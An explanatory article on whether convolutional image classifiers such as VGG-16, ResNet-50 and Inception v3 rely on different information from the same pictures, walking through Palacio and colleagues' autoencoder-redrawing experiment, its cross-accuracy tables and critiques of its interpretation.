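# Do different image classifiers use different information from the same pictures? The evidence, and what it means for ensembles and for transfer between models

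## What does it mean for two classifiers to use different information from the same picture?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one answer from a fixed list of classes, such as "giant panda" or "traffic light". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on labelled pictures. Several of the best-known networks reach similar accuracy, but they may use different information from the same picture to do so. One network might answer "panda" because of the fur, and another because of the bamboo behind the animal. The difference matters to anyone who combines several classifiers, trains one from another's answers, or worries about altered pictures that fool many of them at once.

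### From pixels to an answer

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the picture matches the kernel's pattern. The distance between stops is the stride. A layer has dozens of kernels, each of which produces its own map of results (a channel), and later layers repeat the operation on those maps. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

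Most of the evidence comes from two collections of pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet holds over 15 million labelled pictures in roughly 22,000 categories (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The name usually refers to the subset used in an annual contest, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with ten classes and pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the classifier gives the labelled class the highest probability. Random guessing yields 0.1% on the 1,000-class ImageNet subset and 10% on CIFAR-10.

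Several of the experiments also use the gradient with respect to the input. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability that a network gives to class $c$ on picture $x$, the gradient is the list of derivatives $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, one for each number $x_i$ in the picture. Each derivative is the rate at which the probability rises or falls as that number changes slightly. Training already computes derivatives with respect to the weights by working backwards from the network's output, and the same calculation can continue back to the pixels.

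A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the picture. With two classes, the derivative of the probability $p$ with respect to the underlying score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. So when a network is very confident, the gradient of $p$ can be almost zero even at pixels whose removal would change its answer.

### Four architectures and how they take in pixels

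An architecture is the layout of a network's layers before any training. In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) compared four architectures that recur throughout this research by giving one network pictures rebuilt for another. They used pretrained copies from torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and measured top-1 accuracies on ImageNet of 55.0% for AlexNet, 71.4% for VGG-16, 74.0% for ResNet-50 and 77.1% for Inception v3.

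AlexNet, the network by Krizhevsky and colleagues that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, takes large, widely spaced samples in its first layer. The original had 96 kernels in that layer and used local response normalisation, which divides each output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of neighbouring channels at the same spot. The version in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* has 64 first-layer kernels and no such normalisation. "AlexNet" therefore refers to two slightly different networks, and the experiments with ready-trained copies use the later one.

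*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, which uses 3 × 3 kernels throughout and moves them one pixel at a time. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7 × 7 patch as one layer with a 7 × 7 kernel. With $C$ channels going in and out of each layer, the three layers need $27C^2$ weights instead of $49C^2$, and they apply three non-linear steps instead of one.

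Inception networks, developed further in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015), run convolutions of several sizes side by side and join their outputs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which has shortcuts that add a block's input $x$ to the output of its layers, $F(x)$. The block's output is then $y = F(x) + x$, so the layers have to learn only the correction $F$.

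| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 299 × 299 | 224 × 224 |
| First kernel, stride | 11 × 11, 4 | 3 × 3, 1 | 3 × 3, 2 | 7 × 7, 2 |
| Grid after first layer | 55 × 55 | 224 × 224 | 149 × 149 | 112 × 112 |
| Pooling | overlapping 3 × 3 windows | five rounds of 2 × 2 windows | 3 × 3 windows early, 8 × 8 at the end | one early 3 × 3 round, an average at the end |
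| Normalisation | local response (original); none (torchvision) | none (original); batch (common variant) | batch | batch |

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel to a common mean and spread, computed over a batch of training pictures. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, lists the layers of Inception v3, with batch normalisation directly after each of the early convolutions. Palacio and colleagues also used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which the original VGG-16 did not have.

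As Palacio and colleagues point out, a convolution covers the whole picture as long as its stride is no larger than its kernel. This is true of all four networks, so the table isn't a list of what each one throws away. The networks differ in how evenly they sample the picture. Away from the border, every pixel falls under nine kernel positions in VGG-16's first layer, but under one, two or four in Inception v3's, depending on where it lies. Training could compensate for some of that unevenness or make it worse, and we can't tell which from the layout alone.

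Preprocessing also differs, so the same picture can reach two networks as different sets of numbers. The PyTorch documentation for AlexNet specifies resizing to 256 pixels and cropping the central 224. For Inception v3, PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3* specifies 342 and 299. Both crops keep about 87% of each resized side, so the two networks get nearly the same scene, but Inception v3 gets 1.8 times as many pixels.

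The colour values can differ as well. The standard recipe subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation, which for red gives $(p - 0.485)/0.229$, where $p$ runs from 0 to 1. The Inception v3 code in EasyCV, an open-source vision library, has an optional step that multiplies this by $0.229/0.5$ and adds $(0.485 - 0.5)/0.5$. The result is $2p - 1$, so full red enters the network as 1 instead of 2.25. This rescaling loses no information, because the first layer's weights can absorb it, whereas resizing to fewer pixels loses fine detail that no later layer can restore.

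Newer designs take in pixels differently. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and mixes information among all of them from its first layer on. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, borrows design choices from vision transformers, including a first layer that processes separate patches of 4 × 4 pixels.

### Available, sufficient and used information

"The information a classifier uses" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

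Information is *available* in a picture if some classifier could learn to predict the class from it. The way to find out is to train one. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept a random 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture and blanked the rest. A ResNet20, a small 20-layer relative of ResNet-50, scored 9.98% on these pictures after training on whole ones, which is no better than guessing. The same architecture scored 50.25% when its training pictures were thinned in the same way. So the sparse pixels held a good deal of information about the class, and the first network could not get at it in that form. (This doesn't prove that the first network ignores those pixels in a whole picture. Mostly blank pictures look like nothing in its training data, and it may fail on them for that reason alone.)

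Information is *sufficient* for a trained classifier if the classifier still reaches its answer when everything else is removed. Carter and colleagues define a sufficient subset $S$ as a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier's confidence in its answer, $f_c(x_S)$, is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$. Here $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by an average value. At $\tau = 0.99$, their CIFAR-10 networks needed, on average, less than 5% of the picture. For one ImageNet picture of a giant panda, the subset that was sufficient for Inception v3 at 90% confidence included bamboo.

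Sufficient subsets aren't unique, though. Carter and colleagues ran two search procedures on CIFAR-10 and found different subsets, one of them favouring the edges of the pictures, and both kinds were enough for the network. A sufficient subset shows what would be enough, but the network may have used something else, or much more, when it had the whole picture.

The information a trained model *uses*, its input signal, is whatever its answers depend on when it is given the whole picture. If that information changes and everything else stays the same, the answers change. Claims about "different information" usually refer to this kind. It is the hardest of the three to measure because it is rarely possible to change one thing in a real picture without changing others. For example, smoothing away an animal's fur also blurs its outline.

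### Texture and shape: a worked example

Suppose there are 100 pictures, 50 from each of two classes, and that the texture of an object's surface and the shape of its outline are both clues to its class. Both clues indicate the right class in the same 95 pictures and the wrong class in the other five. Model T uses only texture, and Model S uses only shape.

T and S give the same answer on every one of these pictures. Both get 95 out of 100 right and miss the same five, and because there are only two classes, their wrong answers match too. Their error consistency, which measures how far two classifiers are right and wrong on the same pictures, would be at its maximum. Yet they share no input signal. If the texture is removed and the shapes are left intact, T drops to chance, about 50 out of 100, and S stays at 95.

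Two classifiers can have equal accuracy and make the same mistakes while using different information, if the clues they use occur together in the data, as a cat's fur and outline usually do. Carter and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected that convolutional networks rely more on local texture, such as fur, than on overall shape.

A third model, E, complicates the example. It classifies a picture by texture and shape together when both are present, and by whichever remains when one is missing.

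| Pictures | T | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Texture removed | about 50 | 95 | 95 |
| Shape removed | 95 | about 50 | 95 |
| Both removed | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |

E can classify the picture from either clue alone, so removing one clue at a time doesn't lower its accuracy and wrongly suggests that E uses neither. Only removing both reveals that E depends on them. A real picture has far more than two overlapping clues, too many to test every combination.

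Two classifiers can also make different mistakes while using the same information, so different mistakes only suggest that the information differs. For example, a second texture model might use exactly the same surface pattern as T but require a stronger pattern before it picks the first class. It would disagree with T on borderline pictures.

### Four kinds of test, and why each needs a replicate

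Researchers have four main ways to test whether two networks use different information. They can rebuild pictures to preserve what helps one network, then give them to another. They can mask everything except the regions that matter to one network and measure how another responds. They can compare internal features, the patterns of activity that the same pictures produce inside each network. Or they can compare the networks' mistakes without altering the pictures or looking inside the networks.

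All four yield a number for a pair of networks, say a ResNet and a VGG, but that number reflects the two training runs as well as the two architectures. Each run starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in random order, usually with random cropping and flipping. A second network of the same architecture, trained on the same data from a different random start, is called a replicate, and it will also differ from the first. Only the part of the ResNet–VGG difference that exceeds the ResNet–ResNet difference can count as an effect of architecture.

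In experiments on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues took one ResNet18 and kept only the 5% of pixels in each test picture that mattered most to it. That network classified the reduced pictures with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 27.5% for a VGG16, 29.2% for a ResNet20, and 25.8% for a replicate of the original ResNet18. Because the replicate did no better than the other two networks, their low accuracy isn't strong evidence that different architectures depend on different pixels.

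In this test, switching architecture lowered the score no more than retraining the same one did. The two ResNet18 networks are also rather like T and S. Across five runs, that architecture averaged 95.17% on whole pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, yet one run's best pixels were nearly useless to another. However, Carter and colleagues report only one figure for each receiving network, so the gap between 25.8% and 29.2% means little. The scores are also so close to the 10% floor that a modest effect of architecture could easily go undetected.

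The other tests also need a baseline from replicates, which are networks of the same architecture trained separately. A picture rebuilt to suit one network may depend on accidents of that network's training, in which case a replicate would also do badly on it. Palacio and colleagues tuned their pictures to one ready-trained network per architecture, so their cross-architecture figures have no such baseline. Comparing internal features is difficult because the units inside a network have no fixed order. Unit 17 in one run may most closely match unit 203 in the next, or have no match at all, so a similarity score means little until someone has measured the score between two replicates. Replicates also make different mistakes on borderline pictures, so two architectures have to disagree by more than replicates do before architecture can be the explanation.

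The baseline is often missing partly because training networks can take so long. According to Simonyan and Zisserman, training one VGG network in 2014 took two to three weeks on a machine with four graphics processors, so using an already trained copy is much more attractive than training five new ones. Training takes far less computation on CIFAR-10, where Carter and colleagues trained five networks for each of three architectures.

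Replicates also have to be trained separately from the start. Simonyan and Zisserman initialized some layers of their deeper networks from a shallower network they had already trained, and initialized the rest randomly. Two VGG-16 networks that started from the same shallow network would share part of their training, so comparing them could make separate training runs look more alike than they are.

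## What happens when a classifier is shown pictures rebuilt for another one?

Palacio and colleagues presented the first direct test of this at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2018, using AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. They passed every picture through an additional network trained to redraw it to suit one particular classifier. This training does nothing to preserve details that make no difference to that classifier. They then gave the redrawn pictures to the other classifiers. If one of those does badly on them, the natural, though disputed, inference is that it relied on information the first classifier didn't need.

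They also included a fifth classifier, LeNet-5, as a lower bound. It is a small network from 1998, which they modified to take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

### An autoencoder that redraws almost perfectly

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its encoder compresses the picture, and its decoder redraws it from the compressed version. Palacio and colleagues chose SegNet, an autoencoder originally designed to label each pixel of a photograph with the kind of thing it belongs to. Its encoder has the layout of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, and its decoder has the same layers in reverse order.

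Five rounds of pooling shrink a 256 × 256 picture to an 8 × 8 grid, which would normally leave only a blur to redraw from. SegNet avoids this by storing the position of the largest value in each 2 × 2 pooling window. Suppose a window holds 3 and 9 in its top row and 1 and 4 in its bottom row. The encoder passes on the 9 and records "top right". At the matching stage, the decoder puts a value in the top right corner of an empty window and zeros in the other three corners, and the convolutions that follow fill in the gaps. The exact position of an edge can therefore survive the pooling.

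The first stage of training used no class labels. It minimised the mean squared error between a picture $x$ and its redrawn version $A(x)$, taken over all $n$ pixel values:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(x_k - A(x)_k\big)^2$$

The pictures came from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million photos and other media from Flickr. Palacio and colleagues removed placeholders for deleted photos, very small files and single-colour images, which left about 92.1 million. That was enough to train without repeating a picture, so the training error was also a fair measure of how well the autoencoder worked on new pictures. For comparison, they trained another SegNet on ImageNet, going through the set 72 times to match the total number of training examples. It converged more slowly and less steadily, and they kept the Flickr version.

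### Tuning the decoder to one classifier

In the second stage, the redrawn picture goes into a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of that loss runs back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there into the autoencoder. If $f_i$ is the frozen classifier, $y$ the correct class and $\theta$ the decoder's weights, training now looks for

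$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell\big(f_i(A_\theta(x)),\, y\big).$$

The objective no longer includes the squared error, so the decoder can change colours and textures by any amount as long as the classification loss falls. The encoder stays as it was after the first stage. Palacio and colleagues also tried updating the encoder, alone or together with the decoder, but they got the best results from updating the decoder alone.

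They tuned five copies of the autoencoder in this way, one for each classifier. "VGG-16's pictures" here means the pictures produced by the autoencoder tuned to VGG-16. The top-1 accuracies on the ImageNet validation set are below, in per cent, with the change from the original pictures in brackets.

| Classifier | Original pictures | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder tuned to this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
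| LeNet-5 | 32.30 | 31.08 (−1.22) | 34.85 (+2.55) |
| AlexNet | 54.96 | 51.89 (−3.07) | 56.13 (+1.17) |
| VGG-16 | 71.35 | 67.59 (−3.76) | 71.65 (+0.30) |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02 | 71.19 (−2.83) | 74.94 (+0.92) |
| Inception v3 | 77.12 | 74.42 (−2.70) | 76.71 (−0.41) |

The plain autoencoder lowered the scores of all five classifiers by between 1.2 and 3.8 percentage points. Its pictures are very close to the originals, so it must have lost only a little information, but the classifiers did worse without it. After tuning, four of them scored higher than they had on the original pictures, while Inception v3 remained 0.4 points below its original score.

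A redrawn picture can give a higher accuracy than the original because redrawing can put the same information into a form that the frozen classifier handles better, even though it can't add information about what the camera recorded. In an October 2018 blog post, Palacio and colleagues agree with critics that the decoder is responsible for the gain. They use the restored accuracy only as a guarantee that the signal left in the redrawn pictures is as useful to the classifier as the original was.

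### What tuning does to the pictures

Rebuilding changes the pictures visibly, and the changes differ between classifiers. Palacio and colleagues measured them with histograms in a colour space with three channels, for brightness, green to magenta, and blue to yellow. The pictures rebuilt for VGG-16 differ least from the originals. AlexNet's have a pink hue. ResNet-50's and Inception v3's have a narrower range of brightness, with lighter dark areas and darker bright areas. Inception v3's have also lost most of their blue and taken on a yellow-brown tint.

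The pictures rebuilt for AlexNet and ResNet-50 have a fine checkerboard all over them, and the pattern is much the same whatever the picture shows. If a pixel has the same value in every rebuilt picture, it can't help distinguish a panda from a traffic light. ResNet-50 still scores 74.9% on its checkered pictures, so Palacio and colleagues infer that it didn't need whatever the pattern replaced.

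The experimenters noticed the checkerboard patterns only after tuning, and only for some classifiers, which suggests that the decoder's layout isn't the only cause. Readers in a fast.ai forum discussion, *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacs explain this?*, suspected the gradients instead. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena and colleagues, 2016) explains why gradients passing backwards through strided convolutions can form such patterns by themselves, and the experiment's first author conceded the point.

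Tuning also made the autoencoders useful against noise. Palacio and colleagues added random noise to each value in the validation pictures, drawn uniformly between $-s$ and $s$, and raised $s$ in steps from 0 to 1. The classifiers did worse when the plain autoencoder redrew the noisy pictures, so it had evidently not learned to remove noise. But each classifier did better when its own tuned autoencoder redrew them. AlexNet gained most. It fell below LeNet-5 at $s = 0.3$ on unprocessed pictures, but stayed above LeNet-5 when its autoencoder redrew the pictures first.

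Palacio and colleagues take this as further evidence that tuning isolates what a classifier uses, arguing that the tuned decoder drops noise along with everything else that doesn't help classification. The result fits that explanation, but a decoder that had only learned to exaggerate the useful patterns would also make them easier to recognise under noise.

### Every classifier on every set of pictures

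The main experiment tests each of the five classifiers on pictures redrawn by each of the five tuned autoencoders. Each row below is one set of redrawn pictures, and each column is a classifier. The cells give top-1 accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the relative rate of change (RRC), which compares that accuracy with what one could reasonably expect of the pair.

| Pictures rebuilt for | VGG-16 | LeNet-5 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet | Inception v3 |
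|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6 (1.00) | 29.3 (0.84) | 73.0 (1.02) | 53.6 (0.96) | 74.0 (1.03) |
| LeNet-5 | 4.2 (0.12) | 34.8 (1.00) | 47.3 (1.36) | 30.8 (0.88) | 43.5 (1.25) |
| ResNet-50 | 7.1 (0.10) | 1.6 (0.05) | 74.9 (1.00) | 49.7 (0.89) | 72.5 (0.97) |
| AlexNet | 1.0 (0.02) | 2.1 (0.06) | 9.3 (0.16) | 56.1 (1.00) | 53.8 (0.96) |
| Inception v3 | 45.6 (0.64) | 18.3 (0.52) | 45.4 (0.61) | 30.2 (0.54) | 76.7 (1.00) |

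Each classifier scores highest on the pictures rebuilt for it, but the scores between pairs of classifiers are lopsided. ResNet-50 scores 73.0% on VGG-16's pictures, only two points below its score on its own, while VGG-16 scores 7.1% on ResNet-50's pictures. The scores for ResNet-50 and AlexNet are also lopsided, even though both of their autoencoders produce checkerboards. AlexNet scores 49.7% on ResNet-50's pictures, and ResNet-50 scores 9.3% on AlexNet's.

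VGG-16 scored 67.6% on the plain autoencoder's pictures, so compression alone had lowered its accuracy only slightly. Tuning the decoder to ResNet-50 then brought VGG-16 down to 7.1%, while raising ResNet-50 from 71.2% to 74.9%. Tuning it to VGG-16 instead raised both VGG-16 (67.6% to 71.6%) and ResNet-50 (71.2% to 73.0%). AlexNet also gained (51.9% to 53.6%), while Inception v3 and LeNet-5 lost 0.4 and 1.8 points.

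The other classifiers all do well on pictures rebuilt for VGG-16, but VGG-16 does very poorly on those rebuilt for LeNet-5, AlexNet or ResNet-50. Inception v3 shows the reverse pattern. The others do poorly on pictures rebuilt for it, but it does well on three of their four sets, relative to the classifier each set was rebuilt for. On the fourth set, VGG-16's, it reaches 74.0%.

Calculating RRC takes one division. If $i$ is the classifier that the autoencoder was tuned to and $j$ is the one receiving the pictures, then

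$$\mathrm{RRC}(i \to j) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } j \text{ on } i\text{'s pictures}}{\min\big(\mathrm{acc}(i),\ \mathrm{acc}(j)\big)}.$$

The denominator is the lower of the two accuracies because AlexNet, which scores only 56.1% on its own pictures, can't be expected to score 71.6% on VGG-16's. The RRC is 0.730/0.716 = 1.02 for ResNet-50 on VGG-16's pictures and 0.071/0.716 = 0.10 for VGG-16 on ResNet-50's. The denominator is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the accuracies on the redrawn pictures.

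An RRC can exceed 1. In the most extreme case, ResNet-50 classifies 47.3% of LeNet-5's pictures correctly, while LeNet-5 gets only 34.8% right, which gives an RRC of 1.36. So the tuned pictures still contain information about the class that LeNet-5 doesn't use. Tuning an autoencoder to a classifier evidently doesn't remove all the information that the classifier can't use.

### Which accuracy goes in the denominator?

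The definition doesn't specify whether $\mathrm{acc}(i)$ is accuracy on the original pictures or on the classifier's own redrawn versions. The choice makes no visible difference in the two worked cases, but it does in others. The thresholds that Palacio and colleagues published can be used to check which accuracy is meant.

They report that no RRC falls between 0.17 and 0.52 or between 0.66 and 0.84. With accuracies on the classifiers' own redrawn pictures as denominators, the cross table gives empty stretches of 0.165 to 0.525 and 0.636 to 0.841. With accuracies on the original pictures, they would run from 0.168 to 0.550 and from 0.638 to 0.905. The published upper ends, 0.52 and 0.84, match only the first calculation, which is why the RRC values in the table above use it. The published 0.66 matches neither and may be a slip. (Nothing else depends on it.)

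Those empty stretches arise because, for every set of pictures except Inception v3's, a receiving classifier either keeps most of the expected accuracy or loses nearly all of it. Of the 20 RRC values that remain after leaving out each classifier's score on its own pictures, six are below 0.17 and ten are above 0.84. The four in between are all for Inception v3's pictures.

### From the cross table to an ordering

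Palacio and colleagues use the RRC values to order the sets of pictures with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that sorts things by the attributes they share. They choose a threshold $t$ and count a set as useful to a classifier if the RRC is at least $t$. They then list the classifiers each set is useful to. If the lists can be arranged so that each contains the next, the sets form a single chain from the most widely useful to the least, called a total order. If two lists each contain a classifier missing from the other, their sets can't be ranked against each other.

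Applying the four published thresholds to the RRC values gives these lists.

| Pictures rebuilt for | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.8$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | all five | all five | all five | all but LeNet-5 |
| LeNet-5 | all five | all but VGG-16 | all but VGG-16 | LeNet-5, ResNet-50, Inception v3 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, AlexNet, Inception v3 | ResNet-50, AlexNet, Inception v3 | ResNet-50, AlexNet, Inception v3 | ResNet-50, Inception v3 |
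| AlexNet | ResNet-50, AlexNet, Inception v3 | AlexNet, Inception v3 | AlexNet, Inception v3 | AlexNet, Inception v3 |
| Inception v3 | all five | all five | Inception v3 | Inception v3 |

At a threshold of 0.8, VGG-16's pictures work for the most classifiers, and each following set works for one fewer, in the order LeNet-5, ResNet-50, AlexNet, Inception v3. At 0.2, the first four keep that order, but Inception v3's pictures move from last to tied for first with VGG-16's. All the other classifiers can use some of the information in Inception v3's pictures, which is enough to pass the low threshold but not the high one.

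At 0.9 there is no longer a chain. VGG-16's pictures serve AlexNet but not LeNet-5, and LeNet-5's serve LeNet-5 but not AlexNet.

Palacio and colleagues write that every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 yields a total order, but their numbers don't quite support this. At $t = 0.6$, the pictures rebuilt for Inception v3 work for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 itself, while those rebuilt for LeNet-5 work for every classifier except VGG-16. Neither list contains the other, so the two sets of pictures can't be ordered, and the same is true at any threshold between about 0.53 and 0.64. The other four sets keep the same order from 0.2 to 0.8, but the position of Inception v3's set depends on the threshold.

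### Counting the information left in the pixels

The cross table measures pictures by what classifiers can do with them. Palacio and colleagues also wanted a measure that involves no classifier at test time, and chose mutual information, which says how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

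and it is zero when the two are independent. Here $X$ and $Y$ are the pixel values at matching positions in two pictures. Palacio and colleagues used a normalised version, which keeps the result within fixed bounds.

They made two comparisons with it. One was between each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and its redrawn version, where a high value means that much of the original survives. They call this intra-class mutual information. For inter-class mutual information, they took 25,000 pairs of different pictures and passed both members of each pair through the same autoencoder. Two unrelated photographs should have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, so a high value here points to a pattern that the decoder stamps on everything. (The names have nothing to do with ImageNet's classes, and the blog post uses "intra-class" for the comparison between different pictures.)

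The pictures rebuilt for AlexNet and ResNet-50 had comparatively high inter-class values, as one would expect from the checkerboards. The autoencoder tuned for VGG-16 preserved the most information, followed by those for Inception v3, LeNet-5, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The cross table at a threshold of 0.2 gives the same order, except that VGG-16 and Inception v3 tie for first.

The plain autoencoder preserved more of the original than any of the tuned ones, but every classifier scored lower with it than with its own tuned version. ResNet-50 scored 71.2% on the plain autoencoder's pictures and 74.9% on the checkered ones from its own. Palacio and colleagues conclude that classifiers use parts of a picture that matter little for redrawing it accurately. Squared error weights every pixel equally, whether it belongs to a large patch of sky or to the markings on a bird's wing.

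The pictures rebuilt for Inception v3 rank second for preserved information, yet the other classifiers keep only about half to two thirds of the expected accuracy on them. Part of the reason may be that mutual information is insensitive to consistent recolouring. If every shade of blue became its own shade of brown, the original shade could still be worked out from the new one, so mutual information wouldn't fall, but a classifier trained on ordinary skies might well do worse. The mismatch, which the first author called surprising in the forum discussion, means that the amount of information an autoencoder preserves doesn't determine how widely useful that information is.

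### What Palacio and colleagues concluded

They mainly claim that the architectures rely on different amounts of input signal, and sometimes on different signal altogether. They describe VGG-16 as making "the most exhaustive use" of its input, because every other classifier keeps at least 80% of the expected performance on pictures rebuilt for VGG-16. They consider Inception v3's signal the most distinct. In their reading, Inception v3 uses up to 50% of the signal that the other classifiers pick up, and none of the rest.

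They also conclude that the portion common to all the networks can be as small as 10%, and that a strong classifier such as ResNet-50 can work with 10% or less of the original input. The 10% appears to come from the RRC of 0.10 for VGG-16 on ResNet-50's pictures. The RRC is a ratio of accuracies, so treating it as a share of the signal is a further inference.

According to Palacio and colleagues, the ordering follows neither accuracy nor the number of weights. LeNet-5 has by far the lowest accuracy of the five, but pictures rebuilt for it work for more classifiers than those rebuilt for ResNet-50. AlexNet has more weights than ResNet-50 (roughly 60 million to 26 million) but ranks below it in both the cross table and preserved information.

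Five networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, positive or negative, between original accuracy and preserved information. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is 0.3 between original accuracy and preserved information. Between original accuracy and the ordering at a threshold of 0.8, it is −0.5, mostly because Inception v3, the most accurate of the five, drops to the bottom.

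Palacio and colleagues then use the idea of a limited input signal to reinterpret four earlier findings:

- Other researchers had found AlexNet highly sensitive to local structures, which would make sense if it takes in little of the picture to begin with.
- Changes to the weights of early layers affect a network's answer more than changes to later ones. Early layers are closer to the full signal, so they can discard more of it.
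- Maps of which pixels matter to an answer are coarser for CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet, than for GoogLeNet, an early Inception network.
- Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer four or eight times had hardly changed its accuracy. The researchers who tried this suspected that the network's capacity was exhausted. Palacio and colleagues suggest that the signal reaching that layer was exhausted instead, leaving the additional kernels with nothing new to work on.

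These explanations were made after the fact, and Palacio and colleagues ran no new experiment to test them. If the last one is right, widening the first layers should help where widening the last layer didn't. Palacio and colleagues leave open which parts of an architecture lose the signal.

### Later uses of the method

The same group soon tried the tuned autoencoders as a defence against adversarial examples (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*). In *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. They trained an autoencoder to reproduce sentences, then tuned its decoder to one of three frozen text classifiers.

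One of these classifiers averages the numerical codes of all the words in a sentence before classifying it. Given a film review that ended with "you want to hate it", the decoder tuned to this classifier returned a sentence with a long run of "hate". Repeating a strong word shifts the average, so the result makes sense. Another classifier, a convolutional one, keeps only the largest response to each pattern, so repetition adds nothing, and its decoder didn't repeat words in this way. The link between architecture and redrawn input is easier to see here than in a checkerboard, although Pfeiffer and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

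Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) got a very different result in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*. They trained networks to sharpen, denoise or repair pictures, and like Palacio and colleagues they used the loss of a frozen classifier. But they kept the image-fidelity term in the objective, so the output had to stay close to the clean original as well as being easy to classify. The sharpening network had to restore pictures shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. VGG-16 scored 50.2% on the output of a network trained for fidelity alone, and 61.9% when the training also included VGG-16's own loss. With a ResNet-18's loss instead, VGG-16 still scored 58.2%.

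## Does that experiment show which information each network uses?

VGG-16 scores 67.6% on the plain autoencoder's pictures and 7.1% on those tuned for ResNet-50. Palacio and colleagues explain the drop by saying that tuning discarded details that VGG-16 needs but ResNet-50 doesn't. Another possible explanation is that tuning added patterns that disturb VGG-16 but help ResNet-50, or at least don't harm it. In that case, the pictures could still contain everything VGG-16 relied on.

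### Why the fall fits both readings

Two toy classifiers show how different causes can produce the same scores. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and each is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Classifier R answers by the sign of $a$, and classifier V by the sign of $b$. If a decoder tuned to R redraws every picture as $(a, 0)$, R still gets every picture right, but V scores 50% because the redrawing removes $b$ and V can only guess. In this case, the two classifiers do use different information.

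Now suppose that only $b$ depends on the class, and that a third number, $c$, is 0 in every ordinary photograph. R answers by the sign of $b$, and V by the sign of $b + c$, so on ordinary photographs they use exactly the same information. If the decoder redraws every picture with $c = 5$, R again gets everything right, while V answers "cat" every time and scores 50%. No information has been lost, and subtracting 5 from $b + c$ would fully restore V's accuracy.

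In the second case, the classifiers differ only in how they respond to something no camera produces, which isn't a difference in the information they use from photographs.

Folz and colleagues formalize the removal reading by writing $\tilde{x}_f$ for the portion of a picture $x$ that classifier $f$ effectively uses. They require that $f(\tilde{x}_f) = f(x)$ and that $\tilde{x}_f$ shares less information with $x$ than $x$ does with itself. Many different pictures could meet both conditions, and meeting them shows only that a picture is sufficient for the classifier's answer.

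### Can an added pattern have such a large effect?

A fixed pattern can make a network misclassify pictures even when the pattern is too faint to hide any part of them. Folz and colleagues cite earlier work on universal adversarial perturbations, in which adding one small pattern to every picture in a dataset caused high rates of misclassification.

Added patterns can also improve a classifier's accuracy. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed a square patch for each ImageNet class to help a frozen ResNet-50 recognise that class. They pasted the patch at random positions and angles onto training pictures of the class and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to lower the classification loss. A patch 5% of the size of the picture raised validation accuracy by 26.3%. On artificially corrupted pictures, a patch of the same size raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average,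 although the training had included none of those corruptions.

Salman and colleagues chose each of these patches using the picture's true label, which the tuned autoencoder does not have at test time. The autoencoder would have to recognise the object itself before it could draw a class-specific hint. If it did that well, LeNet-5, which is weak on its own, should have become much more accurate. Its accuracy rose by only 2.55 points over the original pictures, so class-specific hints probably played a small part.

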